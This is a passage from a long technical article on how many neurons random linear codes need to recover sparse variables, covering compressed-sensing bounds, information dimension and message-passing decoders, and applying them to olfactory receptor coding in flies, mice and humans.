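for some constant C. The logarithm comes from the number of possible supports. There are at most (em/k)ᵏ ways to choose k columns out of m. For any one choice, the probability that random columns distort lengths by more than δ falls exponentially as d grows. All the choices are therefore likely to be safe once d exceeds a constant times the logarithm of their number, which is k ln(m/k) + k. The cost of extra variables is small: with k = 100, going from ten million variables to a billion requires only 40% more neurons. Garg and colleagues apply the same formula to the features of language models, with the proviso that the decoder must be nonlinear.

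Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, proved that linear codes cannot improve on k log(m/k) by more than a constant factor if recovery has to be stable. Stability here means that inputs close to sparse ones cause only small errors. Write x₍ₖ₎ for the input x with all but its k largest entries set to zero, and ‖·‖₁ for the sum of absolute values. The requirement is that, for every x,

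‖x̂ − x‖₁ ≤ L‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖₁

with a fixed constant L. The proof starts from a large set of inputs that each have k variables at strength 1, any two of which differ in at least k places. It then surrounds each input with slightly perturbed versions. If perturbed versions of two inputs had the same activation, the decoder would have to return an estimate close to both inputs, and they are too far apart for that. Each input's perturbed versions must therefore fill a separate region of activation space. These regions all have the same volume, and they all fit inside one region that is larger by a constant factor in each of the d dimensions. Their number can thus be at most a constant to the power d. Since the set can be large enough that the logarithm of its size is proportional to k log(m/k), d must be at least proportional to k log(m/k) too.

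The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) stress that the limit applies even to decoders with unlimited computing power. The limit is consistent with the result that 2k neurons suffice, because that result assumes exactly sparse inputs and no noise. Do Ba and colleagues also note that the logarithm arises because the measurements are linear. A code that could list the k largest values and their positions would need only a number of measurements proportional to k.

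### Noise and small unmodelled activity

The restricted isometry property limits the error that noise can cause. Suppose the noise has length at most ε, and a decoder finds some k-sparse x̂ whose activation Ax̂ lies within ε of y. Then Ax̂ and Ax are at most 2ε apart, so x̂ and x are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ) apart. For δ₂ₖ = 0.41, this bound is about 2.6ε.

Basis pursuit adapts to noise by accepting any x for which Ax lies within ε of y. For dictionaries with a suitable restricted isometry constant, Candes and colleagues proved that the error then satisfies

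‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C₁ε + C₂‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖₁/√k

The first term grows in proportion to the noise. The second covers activity outside the k strongest variables, and it can be large even when each value is tiny. For example, if 100 variables have strength 1 and each of the other ten million or so has strength 0.00001, the small values sum to about 100. Dividing that by √100 gives 10, which is also the length of the main signal, so the bound allows an error as large as the main signal.

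The harm from such a background depends on how it aligns with the dictionary. With 4,096 neurons and random directions of length 1, small values with random signs add a vector of length about 0.03 to the activation, which is negligible. If every sign happens to push the activation towards one variable's direction, that variable's readout rises by about 1.25, more than if the variable were active at strength 1. Similarly, Do Ba and colleagues found that when they drew the perturbations in their proof uniformly at random, a number of measurements proportional to k was enough to identify the original inputs. Their lower bound therefore depends on requiring the decoder to work under unfavourable perturbations.

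### Why most inputs allow more active variables than every input

Donoho and Tanner found the exact limits of basis pursuit for large random dictionaries by turning recovery into a problem about solids with flat faces. The inputs whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a many-dimensional version of the octahedron. Its corners are the inputs with one variable at 1 or −1, and an input with k active variables lies on a face with k corners. The dictionary maps this solid into the d dimensions of activation space, where some of the faces land in the interior of its image. Basis pursuit recovers an input if and only if the image of its face is still on the surface. Success therefore depends on which variables are active and on their signs, but not on their magnitudes.

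For the odour code, the solid is an octahedron, and its image is a hexagon with corners at ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) and ±(1, 1). All six corners of the octahedron remain corners of the hexagon, so basis pursuit recovers any odour presented alone. Only six of the octahedron's 12 edges remain edges of the hexagon, so basis pursuit recovers lemon with smoke and mint with smoke, but not lemon with mint. If amounts can be negative, it recovers half of the combinations of two variables and their signs.

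As d, m and k grow with the ratios d/m and k/d fixed, the fraction of k-sparse inputs that basis pursuit recovers from a random dictionary tends to 1 if k/d is below a critical value and to 0 if it is above. With half as many neurons as variables, the critical value is 0.385, or 0.558 if the decoder requires values to be nonnegative. Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse input only if k/d is below 0.089, or 0.134 with the nonnegativity constraint. For 1,000 neurons and 2,000 variables of either sign, it would recover nearly all inputs with up to about 385 active variables, but every input only up to about 89.

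When variables greatly outnumber neurons, Donoho and Tanner's limits take a simple form:

most inputs: d ≈ 2k ln(m/d)
every input: d ≈ 2e · k ln(m/(d√π))

Here e is about 2.72, so recovering every input takes nearly three times as many neurons as recovering most inputs. The difference arises because there are so many inputs to cover. With 200 active variables among ten million, there are about 10¹⁰⁸⁵ ways to choose the active variables and their signs. If basis pursuit failed on only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of these combinations, no experiment would ever find a failure, yet about 10⁹⁸⁵ combinations would still fail. Donoho and Tanner therefore regard the limit for most inputs as the one that matters in practice, and they describe the limit for every input as impossible to observe. According to *Living on the edge* (2013), mathematicians had not yet proved that recovery of every input has its own sharp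 transition.

These theorems assume Gaussian directions, which no brain or trained network has. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, tested whether this matters by solving 2,948,000 recovery problems. Their dictionaries included matrices of random zeros and ones, matrices with mostly zero entries, and random rows of a cosine transform. The success rate passed 50% at almost the same sparsity in all of them. Statistical tests detected differences from the Gaussian case, but these shrank as the problems grew.

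The active variables in the experiments were drawn at random, independently of the dictionary, so the results provide little evidence about codes like the one that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, where co-occurring words often had similar directions. The experiments also used a decoder that assumes nothing about the inputs beyond sparsity and perhaps sign. A decoder that uses the distribution of the values can sometimes tolerate more active variables.

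### Ten million variables in 4,096 neurons

In a layer with 4,096 neurons and ten million variables, the number of active variables that can be recovered depends heavily on the guarantee used. The formula d = C · k · ln(m/k) allows about 190 with C = 2 and about 400 with C = 1, and the order-of-magnitude statement d = O(k log(m/k)) is compatible with both. Donoho and Tanner's formulas, which have definite constants, give 263 for most inputs and 104 for every input. The figure of 104 is slightly too high because its formula approaches the true limit slowly from above.

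| Guarantee | Decoder | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every input, no noise | Search through all supports | 4,095 |
| Every input, no noise | Search through all supports | 2,048 |
| Most inputs, random directions | Basis pursuit | about 263 |
| Every input, random directions | Basis pursuit | about 104 |
| Every input, from coherence, best possible directions | Basis pursuit | 32 |
| Every input, from coherence, random directions | Basis pursuit | 4 |

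Other proofs give weaker constants. Donoho and Tanner quote a bound by Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin with a constant of about 11.7, which guarantees recovery of only about 24 active variables in this layer. The lower bound by Do Ba and colleagues is too permissive. With L = 2, it rules out only values of k above roughly 2,460, while the spark condition already rules out everything above 2,048. It shows how d must grow with k and m but gives little information about a layer of a given size.

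These numbers are consistent with each other. As Shi and colleagues observe, bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, distributions or permitted errors. Even the 263 active variables that basis pursuit can usually recover are less than 0.003% of the ten million.

### What happens past the limit

With more than 2,048 active variables, some inputs produce the same activation as another equally sparse input. With 4,096 or more, any 4,096 independent columns can reproduce any activation exactly, so sparsity no longer distinguishes the correct set of active variables from others.

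When between about 263 and 2,048 variables are active, the activation still determines the input, but basis pursuit usually returns a different one. This wrong answer satisfies Ax̂ = y exactly, so the error can't be detected from the fit. When there is no noise and the directions are random, it can be detected by counting the active variables in the answer. For an input with 400 active variables, basis pursuit would almost always return an answer with 4,096, because a wrong answer with fewer fits only by coincidence. Noise makes this count harder to interpret, since even a good estimate then tends to contain many small spurious values.

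When the wrong explanation is also sparse, nothing in the result reveals the error. For example, basis pursuit decodes equal amounts of lemon and mint as smoke.

### Checking a given dictionary

Some of these guarantees are easier to check for a given dictionary than others. Coherence is easy to compute because it involves only pairs of columns. The spark is much harder. The overview *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) contrasts it with the rank, which is easy to find, and gives a matrix of rank 4 whose spark is only 3. Confirming by enumeration that a dictionary of ten million columns satisfies the spark condition even for k = 2 would mean checking about 4 × 10²⁶ groups of four columns.

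Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing the spark is NP-hard. Their proof turns a graph into a matrix with one column per edge, so that the matrix has a minimal dependent set of columns of a certain size exactly when the graph has k vertices that are all connected to one another. Finding such vertices is a standard NP-hard problem. They also showed that computing the best constants in the restricted isometry and nullspace properties is NP-hard.

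These results concern worst-case matrices, but random ones seem to be hard to certify too. *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that certifying a random Gaussian matrix is computationally hard when k is much larger than √d. Most attempts to construct good matrices without randomness have failed in the same range. So a random dictionary may be very likely to have the property even though nobody can feasibly confirm that a particular one does.

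Success on most inputs is much easier to check. A researcher who knows the dictionary can generate random sparse inputs, run basis pursuit on their activations and count the failures, as Donoho and Tanner did. The result applies only to the distribution that generated the test inputs.

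## The same projections when the distribution of inputs is known

Basis pursuit assumes only that few variables are active. If a decoder also uses the variables' probability distribution (how often they are active and which values they take when active), random directions can carry the same variables in fewer neurons. For some distributions, the number of neurons can be far smaller than the number of active variables. However, recovery then depends on the distribution as well as on sparsity.

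The standard theory assumes m independent variables with the same distribution. Information theorists call whatever generates such inputs a source. The theory keeps the ratio R = d/m of neurons to variables fixed as m grows. In *Rényi information dimension* (2010), Wu and Verdú found the smallest ratio at which the probability of an error can go to zero.

### The information dimension of a source

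If any code is allowed, one neuron is always enough, because a single real number can encode any list of real numbers, for example by interleaving their decimal digits. To exclude such codes, Wu and Verdú required the code to be linear, or the decoder to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the activation changes the estimate by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

The limit depends on how much information it takes to describe a variable ever more precisely. Round a variable X down to a multiple of 1/n. The entropy H of the result is roughly the average number of bits (binary digits) that an efficient description of it takes. The information dimension, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959, measures how fast this number grows with the precision:

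dim(X) = lim H(⌊nX⌋) / log₂ n, as n → ∞

A variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of log₂ n bits, so its dimension is 1. The entropy of a variable that is either on or off stops growing once the rounding separates the two values, so its dimension is 0.

Now suppose that X is zero with probability 1 − γ and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. It takes h(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1 − γ) log₂(1 − γ) bits on average to describe whether X is active. When it is active, its value takes another log₂ n bits, so

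H ≈ h(γ) + γ log₂ n

For γ = 0.1, h(γ) is 0.47 bits. Dividing H by the number of binary digits gives 0.147 at 10 digits and 0.105 at 100. The limit is 0.1, so the dimension is γ. The dimension is also γ for other continuous distributions of the active values. *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (2023) gives the dimension of a general mixture as "the weight of the continuous component".

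A rough count of bits shows why this sets the number of neurons. Describing the variables to one more binary digit of precision takes γm more bits, and d neurons supply at most d bits per digit. So d must be at least about γm, the expected number of active variables. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Wu and Verdú, 2011) proved that random Gaussian directions achieve this limit, and that even a nonlinear code cannot improve on it if recovery has to be robust to noise.

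The number of neurons required no longer includes the logarithmic factor from the last section. Specifying the support takes about k log(m/k) bits, so people often argue that about that many neurons are necessary. Donoho, Javanmard and Montanari (2011), in *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing*, point out that this argument assumes a bounded number of bits per neuron. With unlimited precision, the number of bits needed to specify the support becomes negligible.

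Knowing the distribution of inputs makes efficient decoding possible with fewer neurons. It also lowers the theoretical minimum number of neurons when variables have only a few possible values, but not when active variables take continuous values, because a search for the sparsest explanation already reaches the minimum in that case.

The decoder becomes less robust to noise as the number of neurons approaches the minimum. For γ = 0.1, Wu and Verdú prove that it magnifies an error in the activation at most about 380-fold with twice the minimum number of neurons, and at most about 2 × 10¹⁶-fold with 10% more than the minimum. The typical magnification is probably much smaller. When noise is weak, a formula from statistical physics gives a mean squared error of γ/(R − γ) times the noise variance, which is 1 times the variance in the first case and 10 times in the second. Wu and Verdú did not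 yet have a proof of the method behind this formula, but *All-or-Nothing Phenomena* (2019) cites a later proof by Reeves and Pfister that the method's predictions are exact for Gaussian directions.

### Variables with only a few possible values

If each variable is either on or off, the information dimension is zero. Any fixed ratio of neurons to variables, however small, is then enough in principle to recover the variables, even if half of them are active at once.

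A change of weights shows how this is possible. The antipodal pair of on-or-off features is ambiguous only because its weights, 1 and −1, cancel exactly. With weights 1 and −2, the four inputs produce 0, 1, −2 and −1, so one neuron determines both features. In the same way, a single neuron can carry any number of on-or-off variables:

y = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄ + …

If the activity is 5, the first and third variables must be on. Random weights also work, since two different combinations almost never have exactly the same sum.

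However, this neuron needs about 10³⁰ distinguishable levels of activity to carry 100 variables. Donoho and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the theorem for discrete variables. It holds only in the limit of many variables, and the number of variables at which it becomes accurate probably grows with the number of values each variable can take. So although every number stored in a computer is discrete, because it has finitely many digits, the theorem doesn't imply that such numbers can be recovered in practice from almost no measurements.

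Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, calculated what noise does to this result. In their model, k of m variables are on, the weights are random with variance 1, and each neuron has Gaussian noise with variance σ². When k is a small fraction of m and the noise is not too strong, the critical number of neurons is

d* = 2k ln(m/k) / ln(1 + k/σ²)

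Here k/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio of a single neuron. The best decoder identifies almost the whole support when there are clearly more than d* neurons, but no decoder can identify even a small fixed fraction of it when there are clearly fewer. The formula matches the number of neurons needed to supply enough information, since specifying the support takes about k ln(m/k) units and a noisy neuron can supply at most ½ ln(1 + k/σ²).

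For 100 active variables among ten million, d* is about 3,300 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, about 500 at a ratio of 100, and about 170 at a ratio of a million. Reducing d* to ten neurons would require a ratio of about 10¹⁰⁰. The number of neurons needed therefore depends on the logarithm of m/k again whenever precision is limited, and the result for discrete inputs is of little use when neural activity is noisy.

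### Three limits for one source

Bayesian message passing uses the distribution of the variables and is an efficient alternative to searching for the sparsest explanation. It starts from the variables' average values and repeatedly improves this estimate. Each step subtracts from y the activation that the current estimate would produce, and adds a correction based on the previous step. It then multiplies the result by the transpose of A and adds the product to the estimate. For large random dictionaries, the resulting numbers behave like the true values plus Gaussian noise. The algorithm then replaces each number with the variable's expected value given that number, under the assumed distribution.

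Suppose a variable is zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise Gaussian with variance 1, and that the noise at some step has standard deviation 0.3. The algorithm replaces a reading of 0.5 with 0.05, because the reading is more likely to be noise, but it only reduces a reading of 2 to 1.83. A version of the algorithm that doesn't use the distribution sets small readings to zero and moves the rest towards zero by the same amount. This version has the same recovery limit as basis pursuit.

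*Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2012) compared the limits for a source in which 40% of the variables are active, with Gaussian values. The last column of the table applies these limits to 10,000 variables, about 4,000 of them active.

| Decoder | Uses the distribution | Smallest R | Neurons for 10,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the sparsest explanation | No | 0.40 | 4,000 |
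| Bayesian message passing | Yes | 0.59 | 5,900 |
| Basis pursuit | No | 0.75 | 7,500 |

Wu and Verdú calculate that basis pursuit needs about 3.3 times the minimum number of neurons at γ = 0.1, and that this factor grows like 2 ln(1/γ) as the source becomes sparser and γ approaches zero.

With between 4,000 and 5,900 neurons, the activation almost always determines the input, but no known efficient algorithm recovers it from unstructured random directions. Krzakala and colleagues explain why message passing fails here by measuring how probability is spread over possible inputs, given the activation and the assumed distribution. With more than 5,900 neurons, probability rises steadily towards the correct input, and the algorithm finds it. With fewer, a second, lower peak appears far from the correct input. The algorithm starts from a poor estimate, so it reaches this peak first and stays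 there. Below 4,000 neurons, the highest peak is no longer at the correct input. Simulations with 15,000 variables closely matched these predictions.

They compare the trapped algorithm to a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point because no crystal has started to form. The comparison explains why this algorithm fails but doesn't prove that every efficient algorithm must fail. Some efficient algorithms succeed when the values are discrete. Gamarnik and Zadik (2018), in *High Dimensional Linear Regression using Lattice Basis Reduction*, assume that all values are fractions with the same denominator. Their efficient algorithm recovers every value from a single measurement if the noise is small. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction and Integer Relation*, extend the one-measurement result to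 a broader class of inputs when there is no noise.

The hard range also depends on the source and the noise. Krzakala and colleagues found that it disappears for some sources whose active values cluster around +1 and −1, if at least about 80% of the variables are active. For Gaussian active values with variance 1, it disappears once the noise variance exceeds about 0.0008. Message passing then does as well as any decoder could, but the noise makes exact recovery impossible, and the remaining error may be large.

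### Directions that let recovery spread

A different choice of directions can close the gap. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing*, divided the variables into a chain of blocks. Each group of neurons received input only from its own block and the neighbouring ones. The first block had extra neurons so that message passing could recover its variables first, and recovery could then spread along the chain.

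One test used 50,000 variables in 20 blocks, with 40% of the variables active and 25,000 neurons in total. The first block had one neuron per variable, and the others had about 0.47. Message passing recovered the first block easily. This removed the block's contribution from the next group of neurons, which made the second block easier to recover, and so on along the chain. After a little more than 300 steps, the algorithm had recovered the whole input exactly. With unstructured directions, exact recovery would have required about 29,500 neurons. The extra neurons in the first block add little to the total because the block is small.

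Donoho and colleagues proved that a design of this kind works whenever R exceeds the information dimension. For a source with k active continuous variables, this means k neurons plus a number that becomes negligible relative to m. The proof shows that the average error per variable goes to zero, which is slightly weaker than exact recovery of the whole input. It assumes that the decoder has the correct distribution.

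The chain makes basis pursuit slightly worse. Below its limit, basis pursuit fails because the correct input does not have the smallest sum of absolute values, not because the method gets stuck at a second peak.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

If the assumed distribution excludes values that occur, a decoder can return a wrong answer with no sign of error. In the neuron with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, an activity of 5 means that the first and third variables are on, provided every variable is either on or off. If the second variable can also take the value 2, the same activity can come from the first variable at 1 and the second at 2. A decoder that assumes on-or-off variables will still report the first and third as on.

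Errors in probabilities alone can be harmless when there is no noise. Krzakala and colleagues consider an ideal decoder that samples inputs according to their probability given the activation. They show that it recovers the input whenever R exceeds γ, even if it assumes the wrong activation probability and the wrong distribution of active values. The assumed distribution only has to give zero a positive probability and allow every value that occurs. The correct input has more zeros than any other input that would produce the same activation, and without noise this outweighs all other differences in probability.

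Practical algorithms can do worse when they assume the wrong distribution. When Krzakala and colleagues assumed Gaussian active values for a source whose active values were +1 or −1, message passing with unstructured directions did hardly better than basis pursuit, and worse in a narrow range of sparsity levels. Re-estimating the activation probability and the mean and variance of the active values during decoding often helps. For sources with Gaussian active values, the algorithm learned the correct mean and variance even where it could not recover the input. With the chained design, the Gaussian assumption no longer prevented exact recovery of the +1 and −1 values.

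When the neurons are noisy, assuming a slightly wrong distribution of inputs is like adding more noise. Donoho and colleagues suppose that each true value can be paired with a value from the assumed distribution so that the mean squared difference is s. The effect is roughly the same as adding noise of variance s/R to each neuron, where R is the number of neurons per variable. With half as many neurons as variables, a mean squared difference of 0.001 has the same effect as extra noise of variance 0.002. Small mistakes in the distribution therefore cause small errors, although the size of the error also depends on the source.

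Basis pursuit is less sensitive to the input distribution because its success does not depend on the size of the active values. It needs as many neurons per variable for values of +1 and −1 as for Gaussian values, so it cannot benefit from a distribution that allows recovery from fewer neurons. At γ = 0.1, it needs about 0.33 neurons per variable even if every active value is +1 or −1, where the theoretical minimum is zero. Trained decoders depend on the distribution of their training data and can fail on combinations of variables that were absent from it.

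### One code with several sources

These results leave no single number of variables that a given set of neurons can carry. The recoverability threshold belongs to the code and the source together. Consider 5,000 neurons with random directions for 10,000 variables:

- If 1,900 variables are active, basis pursuit recovers nearly every input.
- If 4,000 are active with Gaussian values, the activation almost always determines the input, but neither basis pursuit nor message passing finds it.
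- If 6,000 are active with Gaussian values, no decoder can recover the input reliably.
- If all 10,000 are active and each is +1 or −1, the activation again determines the input, provided its precision is unlimited.

Donoho and colleagues conclude that information dimension, rather than sparsity, is the structure that makes recovery possible. The last case is their example of a source whose variables are saturated at +1 or −1 nine-tenths of the time and take intermediate values otherwise. Its information dimension is 0.1, although practically every variable is nonzero.

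Dependence between variables can lower the threshold further. *Lossless Linear Analog Compression* (2016) extends the theory to inputs with any joint distribution. It bounds the number of neurons needed by a measure of the dimension of the set in which the inputs lie. If 1,000 variables always rise and fall together in fixed proportions, all inputs lie on one line, and two neurons are enough even though all 1,000 variables are active. If the proportions change, the same two neurons no longer determine the variables.

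## Smell: many thousands of odorants and at most about a thousand receptor types

In smell, the variables are the amounts of different odorants, the molecules an animal can smell. Each sensory neuron usually carries a single type of receptor, so d is the number of receptor types, and each column of the dictionary lists how strongly one odorant drives each type. The last two sections dealt mainly with decoders that use an exact copy of a large random dictionary. But researchers have measured only a small part of any animal's olfactory dictionary, and real receptor responses are neither fully random nor fully linear.

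### Why each receptor type responds to many odorants

*Expert curation of the human and mouse olfactory receptor gene repertoires* (Barnes, Ibarra-Soria and colleagues, 2020) reports 389 protein-coding receptor genes in humans and 1,141 in mice. Fruit flies have about 60 (Kadakia and Emonet, *Front-end Weber-Fechner gain control enhances the fidelity of combinatorial odor coding*, 2019). The number of odorants is much less certain. The usual figure for humans is about 10,000, but there may be billions of molecules with a smell. Even 10,000 odorants would mean about nine for every receptor type in mice, 26 in humans and 170 in flies.

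Most receptor types respond to many odorants, and most odorants activate several types, so the brain has to identify an odorant from the pattern of activity across types. A fly has about 60 receptor types and could smell only about 60 odorants if each type detected just one. But even 50 types, each either active or silent, have more than 10¹⁵ possible patterns of activity.

*Convergent motifs of early olfactory processing are recapitulated by layer-wise efficient coding* (Fernández del Castillo, Pashakhanloo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether broad receptor responses are useful, since they might only be a by-product of molecules fitting loosely into receptors. The researchers generated artificial sparse odours and adjusted every receptor's sensitivity to every odorant to maximise the information that the noisy neural responses carried about the odour. With settings matched to the fly larva,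 which has 21 receptor types, most receptors came to respond to many odorants, although nothing in the model made them bind loosely. The sensitivities spanned about six orders of magnitude, as they do in real larvae. When the researchers added receptor types, a few became specialists, at least a hundred times as sensitive to one odorant as to nearly all others.

The researchers then optimised the next two stages in turn. In most settings this reproduced an arrangement found in both flies and mice, in which each neuron carries one receptor type and neurons with the same type converge on the same glomerulus, a small cluster of nerve endings.

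The larva's sensitivities were measured, but the conclusion that they are useful comes from a model that values an odorant by how often it occurs, and so gives little weight to a rare toxin. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues also cite an argument that laboratory tests use concentrations several orders of magnitude above natural ones. If so, some of the broad responses seen in experiments may play no part in smell under natural conditions.

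### The compressed-sensing account

Food odours typically contain 3 to 40 kinds of molecule, according to *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* (Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2022). That is a tiny fraction of all odorants, so a list of the amount of each odorant in an odour is sparse, with most entries zero. In the compressed-sensing account, the receptors measure this list and later circuits recover it. These circuits are the olfactory cortex in mammals and, in insects, the mushroom body, whose neurons are called Kenyon cells.

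According to this account, receptor responses contain enough information to determine the components of a sparse odour, and the brain extracts those components. Most of the supporting evidence concerns the first claim, and Kadakia and Emonet say it is unknown whether flies use compressed sensing at all.

### A decoder made of two logical steps

Basis pursuit would be slow in a brain because it takes many steps. Zhang and Sharpee (2016), in *A Robust Feedforward Model of the Olfactory System*, proposed a decoder that needs only one pass. It treats every odorant as present or absent and every glomerulus as on or off.

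1. An odour switches on each glomerulus that responds to at least one of its components (a logical OR).
2. The next brain region has one neuron per odorant. This neuron fires only if all the glomeruli that its odorant drives are on (a logical AND).

In the earlier code for lemon, mint and smoke, a smell of lemon by itself switches on only glomerulus 1. Lemon's neuron fires, while the neurons for mint and smoke stay silent because both need glomerulus 2. A smell of smoke by itself switches on both glomeruli, so all three neurons fire, and the decoder wrongly includes lemon and mint in its output.

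This decoder never misses a component that is present, provided each odorant drives at least one glomerulus. Its only errors are false reports. Suppose each odorant drives each glomerulus with probability p, and take an odorant that is absent from a mixture of k others. A glomerulus rules it out if it responds to that odorant but to none of the k that are present, which has probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. A false report occurs when none of the d glomeruli rules the odorant out:

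P(false report) ≈ [1 − p(1 − p)ᵏ]ᵈ

If p is too small, few glomeruli respond to each odorant. If it is too large, the mixture activates nearly all of them. The best value is p = 1/(k + 1), whatever the number of glomeruli. The table gives the average number of false components for 10,000 odorants, calculated from the formula with the best p for each mixture size.

| Receptor types | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
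|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (fly) | 0.7 | over 1,000 | thousands | thousands |
| 389 (human) | almost 0 | 0.01 | 9 | about 290 |
| 1,141 (mouse) | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.3 |

With parameter values for humans, the decoder is nearly perfect for mixtures of 10 components but makes an average of nine false reports for mixtures of 20. These results are averaged over random connections and mixtures, so they don't guarantee the same accuracy for every mixture.

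The decoder needs roughly e · k ln(m/k) receptor types to output no more false components than true ones. This has the same form as the bound for random dictionaries, and Zhang and Sharpee calculate that it is nearly twice the theoretical minimum for on-or-off glomeruli. The decoder works poorly when odours aren't sparse. If a tenth of all odorants were present, it would output at least one false component for about every four true ones, even with as many receptor types as odorants.

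Zhang and Sharpee also compared their decoder with the lasso, a relative of basis pursuit that tolerates noise, using 1,000 odorants and 500 glomeruli. The two-step decoder made fewer errors on very sparse mixtures, even though it used only on-or-off signals and the lasso used graded ones. The lasso did better on larger mixtures but needed more steps as the mixtures grew.

### Evidence for and against the two-step decoder

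The model fits some experiments on damaged or altered noses. In one line of genetically altered mice, a single odorant activates half of the glomeruli, but the mice can still detect other odours in its presence. A glomerulus that is always on cannot rule out any odorant, so the decoder behaves as if it had half as many glomeruli. A glomerulus that is wrongly silent does more harm, because it rules out every odorant that should have activated it. Lowering the firing threshold in the second step makes the decoder tolerate such failures but also produces more false positives.

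The model also predicts that the share of glomeruli an odorant activates equals the share that feeds each neuron in the next region. Measurements from other laboratories roughly match this prediction. In fruit flies, an odorant strongly activates about 9% of glomeruli, and a Kenyon cell receives input from 6.5% to 12.5% of them. In locusts, both figures are about 50%. Zhang and Sharpee infer from p = 1/(k + 1) that flies are adapted to mixtures of about ten components and locusts to single odorants.

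This agreement is weak support for the decoder, which requires each neuron to receive input from exactly the glomeruli that its own odorant drives. Matching percentages don't test that requirement, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe the fly's connections at this stage as apparently disordered. The inferred mixture size also fits badly with the fly's number of receptor types. With 60 receptor types and 10,000 odorants, the decoder would add more than a thousand false components to a ten-component mixture, so it could work only if far fewer odorants mattered to the fly.

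### Decoding from measured receptor responses

Krishnamurthy and colleagues started from recordings of how 24 fly receptor types respond to 110 single odorants. They calculated the responses to mixtures, rather than recording them, by adding up the responses to the components, as in y = Ax. They then decoded the sums by ℓ₁ minimisation and recovered 67% of the approximately 100 million mixtures with five or fewer components.

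Scrambling the table of responses across receptors and odorants did not change decoding performance. Random Gaussian responses did only slightly better, while artificial receptors that each responded to just five odorants did much worse. The paper concludes that accurate decoding depends on the overall spread of strong and weak responses, not on which receptor responds to which odorant.

Their criterion for success was an average squared error of at most 0.01 per odorant, which allows a total squared error of 1.1 over 110 odorants. Component strengths range from 0 to 2, so an estimate could miss one component of strength 1 completely and still count as a success. The researchers report that their findings held for other thresholds. The ratio of 110 odorants to 24 receptor types is also much lower than 10,000 to 60.

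Real odours arrive on top of other smells, and receptors adapt to whatever is already in the air. Kadakia and Emonet modelled 50 fly receptor types and 150 odorants, with responses that level off at high concentrations. Within about a quarter of a second, each receptor type in the model reduces its sensitivity in proportion to the background intensity, as recordings from fly neurons suggest. They used ℓ₁ minimisation to decode a new odour against a background. Adaptation allowed decoding to work over a much wider range of intensities and backgrounds. Without it, decoding worked against a background of one odorant but almost always failed against complex backgrounds.

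Adaptation also changes which odour a pattern of activity indicates, since the same odour produces different responses after different backgrounds. The model's decoder therefore needed information about the current background to use the correct response table. When odours fluctuated as they do in moving air, the decoder did well only if it retained information about the recent past for at least as long as adaptation takes.

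### When odorants block one another

Adding up the responses to individual odorants is a questionable way to predict the response to their mixture. A receptor that is already fully active cannot respond more strongly, and one odorant can block another from activating it. In *Antagonism in olfactory receptor neurons and its implications* (2018), Reddy, Zak and colleagues describe mixture responses as strongly non-additive. Blocking is the kind of error that harms the two-step decoder, because one blocked glomerulus can make the decoder miss a component that is present.

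But blocking may also help. In the model by Reddy and colleagues, it keeps the overall distribution of receptor responses nearly the same regardless of how many components a mixture has, so large mixtures don't fully activate every receptor.

Measurements conflict on whether this happens. *Stable olfactory receptor activation across odor complexity* reports that the number of activated receptors stayed roughly constant as mixtures grew. It also found that responses to most mixtures were close to the sum of the responses to their components, though some receptors deviated from this sum. An imaging study in mice, *Distinct information conveyed to the olfactory bulb by feedforward input* (2024), found that more complex mixtures activated sensory neurons more densely. The OR step of Zhang and Sharpee's model predicts such an increase.

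Recovery may still be possible when responses are non-additive, but the standard theorems do not apply because they assume y = Ax. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues make this point about their own results, and their model omits blocking too.

### Odours with too many components

Whether natural odours are sparse enough depends on which components are counted. *Attractant or Repellent* (2018), a study of meerkats, describes most natural odours as mixtures of dozens or even hundreds of compounds. Zhang and Sharpee call natural odours sparse because a few molecules dominate them. An odour can fit both descriptions, in which case k is small only if the weak components have little effect on the receptors. Several odours in the air at once increase k further.

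The number of possible receptor activity patterns also limits how large mixtures can be if they are all to be told apart. *Implications for human odor sensing revealed from the statistics of odorant-receptor interactions* (2018) assumes 330 on-or-off receptor types and 10,000 odorants. Above about 35 components, there are more possible mixtures than patterns, so some mixtures must share a pattern. With its human receptor count, the two-step decoder starts to average one false component per mixture when mixtures have about 15 components.

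The limit is lower if the brain uses only part of the pattern. *Primacy coding facilitates effective odor discrimination when receptor sensitivities are tuned* (2019) considers a brain that uses only the identities of the eight receptor types that respond first. Even a perfect decoder could then identify the components of a mixture drawn from 1,000 possible odorants only if the mixture contained at most six.

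### Recordings from the olfactory cortex

Bolding and Franks (2017), in *Complementary codes for odor identity and intensity in olfactory cortex*, recorded 459 neurons in awake mice. Each of six odorants activated, on average, 6.7% of the neurons and suppressed another 13.3%. If the cortex had a separate neuron, or a separate and equal share of neurons, for each of 10,000 odorants, a single odorant should activate about 0.01% of the cells.

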